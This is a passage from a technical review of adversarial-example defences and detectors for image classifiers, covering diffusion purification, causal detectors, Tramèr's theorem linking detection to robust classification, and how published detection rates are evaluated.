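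CausalDiff has two such searches, one over pixels and one over factors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do not say whether their attack kept the second derivatives. If it did not, the attacker could still compute gradients through the encoder's first guess, provided the program kept that link, but those gradients would leave out how the image affects the steps of each search.

Attacks that use correct gradients do not defeat every defence of this type. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the whole optimisation on 128 images, an earlier likelihood-based method kept 74.2% accuracy, and one that also models typical attack patterns kept 85.5%. They did not test CausalDiff, so its true accuracy could be close to the published figure or far below it.

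### How the figures for DiffPure fell

DiffPure's results can depend heavily on the test. The first five figures below come from Li, Sun and colleagues. The last two come from *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), which corrected several errors in earlier gradient computations. All use CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Test | Accuracy of DiffPure under attack |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4% |
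| Original test, approximate gradients | 71.3% |
| Full gradients, few steps or samples | 53.5% |
| Better approximation of the gradients | 51.1% |
| Full gradients, 200 steps, 20 samples | 45.8% |
| Corrected gradients, majority vote of ten runs | 39.5% |
| Corrected gradients, all ten runs must be right | 17.2% |

The last row reflects a problem specific to random defences. If a defence has a 10% chance of mislabelling an attacked image on each run, an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already criticised tests that run the defence only once. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that there is still dispute over how a test should treat randomness. The answer depends partly on whether the attacker can try again. CausalDiff draws random noise in both searches,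 so it also needs to be tested over repeated runs.

The randomness may also be the main source of protection. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that diffusion defences mostly evade the attacker's chosen direction and do little to remove the perturbation. This would undermine the explanation that they work by restoring the original image, but CausalDiff's factor search could still work as intended.

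Kassis and colleagues also re-tested MimicDiffusion, which uses the suspect image only to guide the generation of a new one. The earlier evaluation had left out second derivatives. In the re-test, accuracy fell from 92.67% to 2.73% when every run had to classify the image correctly. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimisation at test time because testing them takes a lot of computation and is unreliable, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

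### Whether the first factor is a cause

Zhang, Chen and colleagues plotted the factors of 5,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. The values of s cluster by class, with some overlap between dogs, cats and birds, while z shows no relation to the class. They also generated images from s alone, and for a photograph of a brown horse's head, the result was a generic horse.

These results show that s predicts the label and z does not, which is what the objective rewards. They do not show that s contains only causes of the label. If CausalDiff were trained on the digits from the two schools, where 90% of the digits on yellow paper are sevens, the right solution would put the digit in S and the paper colour in Z. But the objective penalises this solution, because digit and colour share 0.53 bits of information in these data. If S instead contains both the digit and the colour, and Z only the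 pupil's handwriting, S predicts the label just as well, the factors still reproduce the image, and they share no information. This second solution scores better on the objective, although it lets the classifier use the paper colour.

This trouble arises because CausalDiff's graph has no confounder, such as the school, linking S and Z. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training can recover the true factors in such models under mild conditions, but they do not check whether photographs meet those conditions. An experiment could test the separation more directly by placing the same horse on different backgrounds and measuring whether s stays the same.

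### An unused alarm

CausalDiff labels every image instead of flagging those that may be adversarial. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the likelihoods of 512 clean and attacked images and found that the two groups differ more clearly at small timesteps, because heavy noise masks the attack. They therefore chose the first 50 timesteps for cleaning. They set no threshold for detecting attacks and report no detection rate or false positive rate.

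Such a detector would take little compute, since it needs only a few runs of the diffusion network and no factor search. It would have to score the image before cleaning, because cleaning raises the likelihood. It would not depend on S or Z, so even a good detection rate would not be evidence for the causal model.

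## What an attacker who knows the detector can do

FGSM, PGD and C&W are not designed to evade the detector, so they do not control whether their images get suspicious scores. CausAdv's correlation rule flagged a high proportion of FGSM images, which shows only how such images usually score. An attacker who knows the detector can choose any image within the perturbation budget, and needs only one that the classifier mislabels and the detector scores as normal. Detection rates for standard attacks do not show whether such an image exists.

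*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and restricted only by the agreed limits, such as the budget. It also recommends judging a defence image by image, using whichever attack works best on each. Suppose two attacks are applied to the same photographs, and a detector catches 80% of the altered images from each but never misses the same photograph both times. An attacker who can try both attacks gets past the detector on 40% of the photographs, so the detection rate against that attacker is 60%.

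### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every attack within a budget ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to use. Readers can use this theorem to check how plausible a detection rate is before anyone has designed an informed attack.

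The detector here is a classifier that can also flag an image instead of labelling it. It succeeds on a photograph x with correct label y if

- it gives x the label y without flagging it, and
- it flags or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x.

A defense's robust accuracy with detection is the share of photographs on which it succeeds. A defender gains nothing by flagging everything, because of the first condition.

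The new classifier receives an image x̂ that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2. It works in three steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it does not flag x̂, return its label.
2. If it does, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does not flag, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the detector succeeds at ε on a photograph x, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x. A label from step 1 is correct, because the detector gives no wrong labels within ε of x. Step 2 may return the label of another image, x′, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Then x′ is within ε of x, so its label is also correct. Step 3 never happens, because the search in step 2 covers x itself, which the detector does not flag. The classifier is therefore right at ε/2 wherever the detector succeeds at ε.

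For example, suppose an image is a single number, with clean cats at 0, clean dogs at 10 and a budget of 8. A detector labels everything from −1 to 1 "cat" and everything from 9 to 11 "dog", and flags the rest. If an attacker moves a cat to 4, the detector flags it. The search then extends 4 in each direction, from 0 to 8, and finds only the label "cat". If the attacker could move the cat to 5 and the search extended 5 in each direction, it would cover 0 to 10 and find both labels. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

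The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a defender can build a detector that flags every image within ε/2 of one the classifier labels differently. If an attacker moves a photograph by up to ε, the classifier still correctly labels the image halfway between the original and the altered version. If it mislabels the altered image, the two labels differ and the detector flags the altered image. The detector also flags clean photographs near which the classifier makes mistakes.

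Defences with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compares a detector that guarantees 37% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 with a classifier that guarantees 39% at up to 4/255. When both limits are doubled, the detector guarantees 32% and the classifier 33%.

### Whether a very slow classifier counts

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a change of up to 4 levels, the search in step 2 covers about 10¹⁴³⁶⁴⁰ images. One could object that a classifier nobody can run is little help in judging whether a detector's results are believable.

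Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but it does much worse on new ones. Because the construction needs no extra data, it would be surprising if it produced even a slow classifier with far better robust accuracy. Tramèr presents this argument as evidence rather than proof.

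Newer theory gives the objection some support. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. Their proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and concerns generative tasks, so it does not show how much a search would help with photographs.

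### What published detection rates imply

Most papers report error rates for a detector, not its robust accuracy with detection. Tramèr therefore uses a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − error rate on clean images

The bound is conservative because it counts a photograph twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and compared each with the best classifier known at half the budget. Twelve implied a more robust classifier than any then known, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The table shows three of the 14.

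| Detector | Images and budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking of influential pixels (Jha and colleagues) | ImageNet, 2 levels | at least 30% | 55% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 distance of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Generative classifier (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma) | CIFAR-10, 26 levels | at least 80% | 44% |

An attack that used knowledge of the detector had already beaten the generative classifier and its detector in 2020, so the suspicion was justified in this case. The masking method's results don't imply anything extraordinary, largely because it raises so many false alarms.

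The theorem does not cover the adversarial patches on which masking did best. It applies only to distances where two small changes never add up to more than one change of their combined size. Patch size fails this condition because two small patches in opposite corners do not make one patch of twice the size. The bound also can't be computed from an AUROC alone.

### CausAdv at half the budget

For CausAdv's correlation rule on ImageNet, the budget is 8 levels and the false positive rate is 29.8%. VGG16 mislabels about 29.5% of clean photographs. The table shows the robust accuracy that would follow at 4 levels if one of the rule's detection rates held against every change of up to 8 levels. The lower figure assumes that no photograph has more than one kind of error, and the higher figure assumes that the errors overlap as much as possible.

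| Assumed detection rate | Measured on | Implied robust accuracy at 4 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | BIM | 40.7–70.2% |
| 91.4% | FGSM, targeted | 32.1–70.2% |
| 85.8% | PGD, targeted | 26.4–70.2% |
| 66.0% | Square | 6.7–66.0% |

The best ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench reach about 60% accuracy under attack at 4 levels, so the lower figures are unremarkable. Training on a web-scale image collection has raised the record by about 11 points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 40.0% for a RobustBench network whose clean accuracy of 70.5% matches VGG16's.

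The higher figures would be surprising because they match the best classifiers but would come from an ordinary VGG16 that Debbi did not train to resist attacks and that BIM still fools easily at 4 levels. The errors may well overlap a lot, because the rule probably flags many of the photographs that VGG16 mislabels. But a rate that holds against every change cannot be higher than the lowest rate measured, so only the last row is consistent with Debbi's results. The range in that row is too wide to support or refute the method.

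CausAdv's CIFAR-10 rates are more suspicious. Given a budget of 24 levels, a false-positive rate of 10.1% and a clean error of 6.9%, they imply a robust accuracy at 12 levels of at least 53% to 71%, depending on the attack. The best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 59% at 10 levels and 44% at 13. All seven CausAdv rates except the one for untargeted PGD imply more than 59%. However, many of the attacks used to measure these rates had failed to fool the network.

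### The record of re-tested defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors. Many missed adversarial inputs even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial inputs from natural images are not inherent to adversarial inputs. Likewise, the unusual pattern of filter effects that a causal detector relies on may be specific to a particular attack rather than typical of adversarial inputs in general.

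In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. The original papers had already included tests with attackers who knew the defence, but all thirteen defences still failed to perform as claimed. No single strategy would have worked against all of them. The researchers concluded that such tests cannot be automated, because each has to fit the defence. How strongly a passed test supports a defence therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to break it.

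### How evaluation has changed

AutoAttack and RobustBench now provide a common standard for evaluating classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models and 30 ImageNet models on the main RobustBench lists. Detectors had no comparable benchmark when Tramèr wrote in 2021, and AutoAttack by itself targets only the classifier.

Several recent papers report tests of detectors against attackers who know how the detector works, including *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026). *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector.

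Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) say in *Learning to Verify* that a credible test needs an attack aimed at each detector's own score, attacks that the detector did not see in training, a check that every image stays within the budget, and a report of how often the attacks succeed. They tested their own detector and four existing ones this way. The table shows the results for three of the five on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels.

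| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.027 | 0.5% |
| Distance from typical features (Mahalanobis) | 0.006 | 0.0% |
| New verifier | 0.791 | 38.8% |

An AUROC near zero means that the attacked images looked less suspicious than nearly all the clean ones.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the verifier, a copy of the classifier, to recover the correct label from attacked images. The system flags an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. Without the training on attacked images, the AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.010 in one comparison. The detector thus depends on a more robust classifier, as one would expect if detecting attacked images is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

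Their result also passes Tramèr's check. With 5.6% false positives, a clean error of 7.0% and 57.2% of attacks missed, it implies a robust accuracy of at least 30% at 4 levels. That is far below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best classifier at that budget. Even the 30% may be too high, because each attack had to produce one assigned label, whereas a real attacker could choose whichever label was easiest. When attacks were limited by an L2 distance of 3.0 instead, the detector missed 96% of them on CIFAR-10.

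### Which causal methods faced an informed attacker

If a defence consists only of trained weights, as CausalAdv does, an attack that follows the gradient of the trained network already takes the defence into account. An attacker has to design a specific attack for a defence that uses a separate detector, random masking or a search at test time.

| Method | Test with an informed attacker |
|---|---|
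| Autoencoder features (2019) | No, and no detection rate for standard attacks either |
| Masking of influential pixels | No |
| ML-LOO | Yes, but with a substitute for the real score; 36% of attacks fooled both classifier and detector |
| Sliding mask | No |
| CausAdv | No |
| Deep CAMA | In part; the attacks did not take the fine-tuning into account |
| CausalAdv | Yes, including an attack on its alignment loss |
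| CiiV | In part; no averaging over the random views |
| CausalDiff | In part; gradients through the whole defence, but perhaps without second derivatives |

Among the post-hoc detectors, only ML-LOO has a measured detection rate against an attacker trying to evade it. The built-in methods have better evidence, but the figures for CiiV and CausalDiff could still fall under a more thorough test, as DiffPure's did.

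### Attackers with less knowledge or fewer attempts

Tramèr's theorem concerns an attacker who can find the worst change within the budget. Defenders can reply that few real attackers can do this, and that a detector is useful if it makes attacks harder. With ML-LOO, for example, fewer attacks succeeded, and the changes to the images were larger, which makes them easier for people to notice. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that a classifier with an extra "adversarial" label either caught more than 80% of adversarial inputs or forced the attacker to make changes more than 150% larger.

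A detector can also help against an attacker who has to experiment on the live system. If the attack takes 1,000 queries and the detector flags each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of finishing without an alarm is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The operator could block the account after an alarm, but this only works if ordinary users rarely set one off. At CausAdv's false positive rate on ImageNet, an honest user who submitted 1,000 photographs would set off about 298 alarms.

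Keeping part of the detector secret can also help. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's features with those of a copy whose pixel values are rounded according to a secret key. Detection accuracy was 97% to 98% for most standard attacks on CIFAR-10. When the attacker knew the design but not the key, the method still detected 84% to 90% of attacks across three datasets. The paper proves that attacks leave a detectable trace under certain assumptions, but it does not test an attacker who has the key.

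*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fail against an attacker with full access might still hold against a weaker one. It tests nine defences against informed attackers of varying strength who cannot see inside the model. None of the causal detectors in the table above has had a comparable test, so the defenders' reply is plausible but untested for them.

An attacker with limited access can sometimes still succeed by preparing images on a different network. In *Where and How to Attack?*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to judge whether a face is young. Of the PGD images made for the first, 51% also fooled the second. The share was below 1% on simple synthetic pictures of a pendulum, so success depends on the task.

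### Changes that respect the causal process

Cai and colleagues also question the usual assumption that an attacker can change one part of an input without affecting the rest. In a bank's records, if an applicant's income rises and the debt stays the same, the debt-to-income ratio must fall. An attack that changes only the income produces a record that could not occur. They therefore study altered inputs in which a causal model of the data determines how each change affects the other features. In the pendulum pictures, for example, moving the light also moves the shadow.

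If all the variables are observed, changing another cause of one of the label's effects, and letting the consequences follow, leaves the correct prediction rule intact. But the rule does change if an effect of the label starts to come about in a different way, so a classifier that learned the old rule can go wrong while the true label stays the same.

Altered pendulum pictures fooled adversarially trained networks more than 98% of the time, even when the pictures had been prepared on a different network. PGD pictures prepared the same way on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained networks less than 1% of the time. Altered face images fooled them 42% to 47% of the time.

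These changes can be much larger than any pixel budget allows, so neither robust accuracy at a budget of 8 levels nor Tramèr's theorem for that budget applies to them. They could also be hard for detectors that look for unnatural images to catch, since the altered picture follows the same process as a real one. This is still a conjecture, because Cai and colleagues tested classifiers, not detectors. They also didn't test deep CAMA or CausalAdv, which are meant to handle changes in factors other than the label.

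An attacker of this kind needs to know the causal process, and built-in defences need the same knowledge. Cai and colleagues had the exact causal graph for the synthetic pendulum but only an incomplete one for faces. With full access to an ordinary ResNet-50, their method fooled it on 76% of the faces, while PGD fooled it on all of them. They suggest that the incomplete graph explains the difference.

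## Whether causal scores beat non-causal ones

CausAdv, ML-LOO and the masking check all compare a network's output before and after a defender removes something. Many other detectors compute a score without removing anything. If these detectors do as well on the same images, the causal part of a method is unnecessary, even if the method has a high detection rate.

### What an intervention can add

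A trained network has no hidden confounders, because anyone with the weights can inspect every value that influences both a filter and the output. A sceptic can therefore argue that a filter's causal effect is just another function of the input and the weights, like a logit or a gradient. The effect on the output is real, but it may not differ between clean and attacked images.

In the simplest case, the score for a label is a weighted sum of activations, s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, and removing feature k lowers s by exactly wₖaₖ. The defender can calculate this amount from one ordinary run, without intervening.

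The reply is that networks are not linear, so an intervention can show how they behave away from the states they normally enter. Take a network with s = max(a, b) and two images:

| | a | b | s | Gradient for a | Fall in s when a is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Second image | 5 | 4.9 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The score and the gradient are the same for both images. Only the removal shows that the second decision has a backup.

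The sceptic can correctly answer that b is an activation too, so a detector that reads both a and b already has this information. The same applies to CausAdv, whose CI vector is a fixed function of the activations in the last convolutional layer. Interventions therefore cannot add information, but they may condense it into a more useful form, because a detector that reads activations has to learn from examples how the later layers combine them, while a removal runs those layers directly. Interventions may also add noise, since an unnatural activation can trigger behaviour that no real image would.

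### An experiment that would decide it

The comparison needs the same network, images, attacks and features, with and without interventions. For VGG16, a tester could compute three lists of 512 numbers for each image:

- the average activation of each filter
- each activation multiplied by its gradient, which estimates the effect of removal from a single run
- the measured effect of removing each filter

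The tester would then train the same simple classifier on each list to detect attacks, with a threshold that flags 1% of separate clean images. If the classifier detected clearly more attacks with the third list than with the second, the gain would come from states the network does not normally enter. If it did just as well with the first list, the removals would be unnecessary. The tester should count only attacks that fooled the network, include the network's confidence as a fourth score, and attack each detector separately.

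The published tests of CausAdv do not include this experiment, and CausAdv's comparison with other defences measured how often they restored the right label. ML-LOO came closer, finding that removing pixels detected adversarial inputs better than Integrated Gradients did. This favours actually removing pixels over using gradients, but it does not show that removing pixels works better than using the activations themselves.

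### Three older scores

Feature squeezing compares the network's output probabilities p for an image x and a simplified copy x′, for example one with smoothed pixels:

score = ‖ p(x) − p(x′) ‖₁

The score runs from 0, when the probabilities do not change, to 2, when all the probability moves to other labels. Smoothing an image is as much an intervention as blacking out its pixels, although researchers usually class this score as non-causal. The sliding-mask score, which counts as causal, also comes from altering the image and measuring the output probabilities.

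Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line and quadruples it if they fill a plane. With distances r₁ to rₖ from an image's features to those of its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

LID = −1 / [ average over i of log( rᵢ / rₖ ) ]

Attacked images should have a higher value, because the attack pushes them away from the surface near which clean images lie.

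The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features z lie from the average features μ of a label, relative to the normal spread:

d = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to d for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. The detector computes d for every label and keeps the smallest value.

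An outlier can distort the estimates of the mean μ and covariance Σ. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate both from the most compact subset of clean samples, the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. A second version discards individual suspicious feature values instead of whole samples. They apply the score to adversarial inputs, machine-written text, false statements by language models and watermarks.

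Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge and that the estimates have a high breakdown point, the share of bad reference samples needed to make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Neither result implies that attacked images lie far from clean ones. Without changing the reference samples, an attacker can choose an image whose features look normal. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's test of such attacks, the Mahalanobis detector caught none.

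### Functional attribution

A newer detector changes the network's weights instead of the image or its activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes many small random changes to the weights, keeping them close to the trained values. After each change, it records the network's loss on every test image and on a set of trusted images, using the labels that the original network predicted. If two images depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. A test image is suspicious if its loss correlates weakly with those of the trusted images.

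For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.982 on PGD, 0.972 on AutoAttack, 0.888 on Square and 0.880 on FGSM. These figures come from a version that scores all the test images together and uses the correlations among them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues think this version benefits when several abnormal inputs share a mechanism, so it may do worse when attacks are rare or arrive one at a time. They give no attack budget and do not test an informed attacker or any other detector on these attacks.

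They do compare their score with simpler ones on a related task, recognising images unlike the training data. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROCs in percent were:

| Score | Similar-looking new images | Very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| Network's highest probability | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Functional attribution, one image at a time | 86.5 | 90.4 |
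| Functional attribution, all images together | 85.2 | 93.9 |

Changing the weights thousands of times did no better than reading the network's confidence, except when the method could use all the test images at once. The test images were not attacks, so the result may not carry over to adversarial inputs.

The theory behind the method also gives the sceptic some support. To a first approximation, the covariance between two images' losses is

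∇ℓ(x)ᵀ · (βH + γI)⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(x′)

where ℓ is the loss, H describes how sharply the loss on trusted images curves around the trained weights, and β and γ control the size of the random changes. Every term comes from the unchanged network. If the approximation were exact, changing the weights would only be a convenient way to compute it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues caution that it is not strictly valid for real networks.

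Their explanation of why the method works concerns backdoors, which an attacker must hide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the network's output on clean images. An ordinary network that PGD fools has no backdoor, so this reasoning does not directly explain the results on adversarial inputs.

### Detecting attacks from the image alone

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the 2019 autoencoder study) detects adversarial images without using the attacked network. It computes 51 numbers from each image. Nine describe the image's frequencies, 39 its brightness gradients, two its edges and texture, and one its distance from a set of normal images. A small classifier then uses these numbers to label the image clean or adversarial.

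When trained and tested on the same attack, XGBoost, the best of three classifiers, had an accuracy of 99.75% on FGSM, 99.85% on PGD and 99.70% on C&W. Half of the test images were clean. When the training and test attacks differed, its accuracy averaged 95.2%. For example, it reached 91.6% on C&W after training on PGD. If such rates held against every possible attack, Tramèr's theorem would imply that a remarkably robust classifier exists, but these attacks targeted the image classifier, not the 51 features.

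High accuracy without any access to the network is still a problem for causal detectors, because it suggests that standard attacks leave traces in the pixels, and a causal score may partly reflect those traces too. FeatureLens needs the same random-noise test as CausAdv.

Yang and colleagues also offer two theorems. The first is that an attack moves the full list of features at least as far as it moves two of them. This is true of any list, and both movements can be zero. The second constructs a boundary between one clean image and its attacked copy, but a detector needs a single boundary that works for all images.

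### What the detector with provable claims proves

Kaul and colleagues' detector has a more ambitious theory. It compares an image's features with a secretly rounded copy of the image, in which each pixel value is rounded to a nearby prime. At two decimal places, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit determines whether the copy gets 0.37 or 0.41. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours once by network features and once by rounded pixels. It then uses the Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance to measure how badly the distances within the two groups match.

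The main theorem states that, with high probability,

| GW²(attacked) − GW²(clean) | ≥ τ, with τ = max( L_adv − U_clean, L_clean − U_adv, 0 )

L is a lower bound on the mismatch for attacked images, and U is an upper bound for clean images. If τ is positive and the detector estimates GW² to within τ/3, a threshold between the two ranges classifies every image correctly. But τ can be zero, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee any gap between the ranges.

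The lower bound for attacked images is

L_adv = 2θ(1 − θ) · (γ − D)² if γ > D, and 0 otherwise

Here γ is the gap in feature space between a near and a far group of neighbours, θ is the share in the far group, and D is the largest distance between neighbours in the rounded space. In Kaul and colleagues' illustrated example, γ is 3.567. Two CIFAR-10 images whose values typically differ by 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, are 0.1 · √3072 ≈ 5.5 apart. If the neighbours are that far apart, L_adv is zero. A positive τ would then require clean images to have the larger mismatch, which is the opposite of what the detector is meant to find.

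Kaul and colleagues also claim that τ grows with the number of pixels and the square of the attack budget. This does not follow from their assumption about attacks, which only sets an upper limit on how far the features move on average and so cannot show that attacks move them far. The explicit version of L_adv in their appendix also gets smaller as the budget grows.

The theory also assumes that an attack leaves the nearest neighbours in the rounded space unchanged, and it covers only an image's immediate neighbourhood. The detector, however, feeds six numbers into a trained classifier, and three of them come from a wider neighbourhood. Accuracy was roughly 65% to 83% with either set of three alone and 97% to 98% with all six. The theorem therefore does not cover the detector that achieved the high accuracy.

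### Why the published figures do not give a ranking

Even tests on the same network and attacks can favour one detector. Kaul and colleagues report these accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Their detector | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.8% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | 97.9% | 68.9% | 82.7% |
| C&W | 97.0% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| FGSM | 98.0% | 73.8% | 60.9% |
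| Square | 97.6% | 89.2% | 88.5% |

The Mahalanobis threshold flags 15% of clean training images, and the feature squeezing threshold flags 20%. If the same rates hold on a test set that is half clean, the detectors' accuracy cannot exceed 92.5% and 90%, respectively, even if they catch every attack. Mahalanobis is close to its limit on PGD, at 91.3%. The large gaps on AutoAttack and FGSM need another explanation.

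The papers report different metrics. On CIFAR-10, CausAdv's correlation rule flagged 86.3% of targeted PGD images and 10.1% of clean ones. That is one point on an ROC curve, and the area under the curve could be between 0.78 and 0.99. Functional attribution's area of 0.982 falls inside this range, so these results don't establish which method is better. The CausAdv test also used a different network and a perturbation budget of 24 levels, and most of its PGD attacks had failed.

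An AUROC also doesn't determine the detection rate at a usable threshold. One detector with an AUROC of 0.88 might catch 76% of attacks with no false alarms, while another catches none until it flags 12% of clean images. Functional attribution's AUROC of 0.880 on FGSM is consistent with either case.

### Running costs

The Mahalanobis distance needs only the run that classifies the image, plus a little arithmetic. Feature squeezing needs one more run for each simplified copy of the image. FeatureLens needs no run of the network, and its classifiers have only 1,000 to 30,000 parameters.

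For each of its 512 removals, CausAdv reruns only VGG16's three fully connected layers, which account for about 0.12 billion of the network's 15.5 billion multiplications. Together, the reruns take about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network. False alarms are a much bigger obstacle to using CausAdv than computing time.

Removing pixels takes more computation. Lyons Keenan and colleagues timed a detector that runs a ResNet-18 100 times per image, which took 3 milliseconds per image on an H100 graphics card. At that speed, ML-LOO's 3,072 runs for a CIFAR-10 image would take about 90 milliseconds. Integrated Gradients needs repeated gradient computations instead.

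Functional attribution took 120 milliseconds per image with 2,000 sets of weights and about 15 milliseconds with 250 sets, which detected backdoors almost as well. These times assume a large batch, because all the images share the gradient steps that produce the new weights. To judge images as they arrive, a defender would have to repeat those steps or store the altered networks. Storing 250 copies of a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, takes roughly 11 gigabytes.

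Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a score that needs little computation on every input, and their own, which needs more, only on the inputs that the first one flags. This saves computation and can remove false alarms, but it can't catch attacks that the first score misses.
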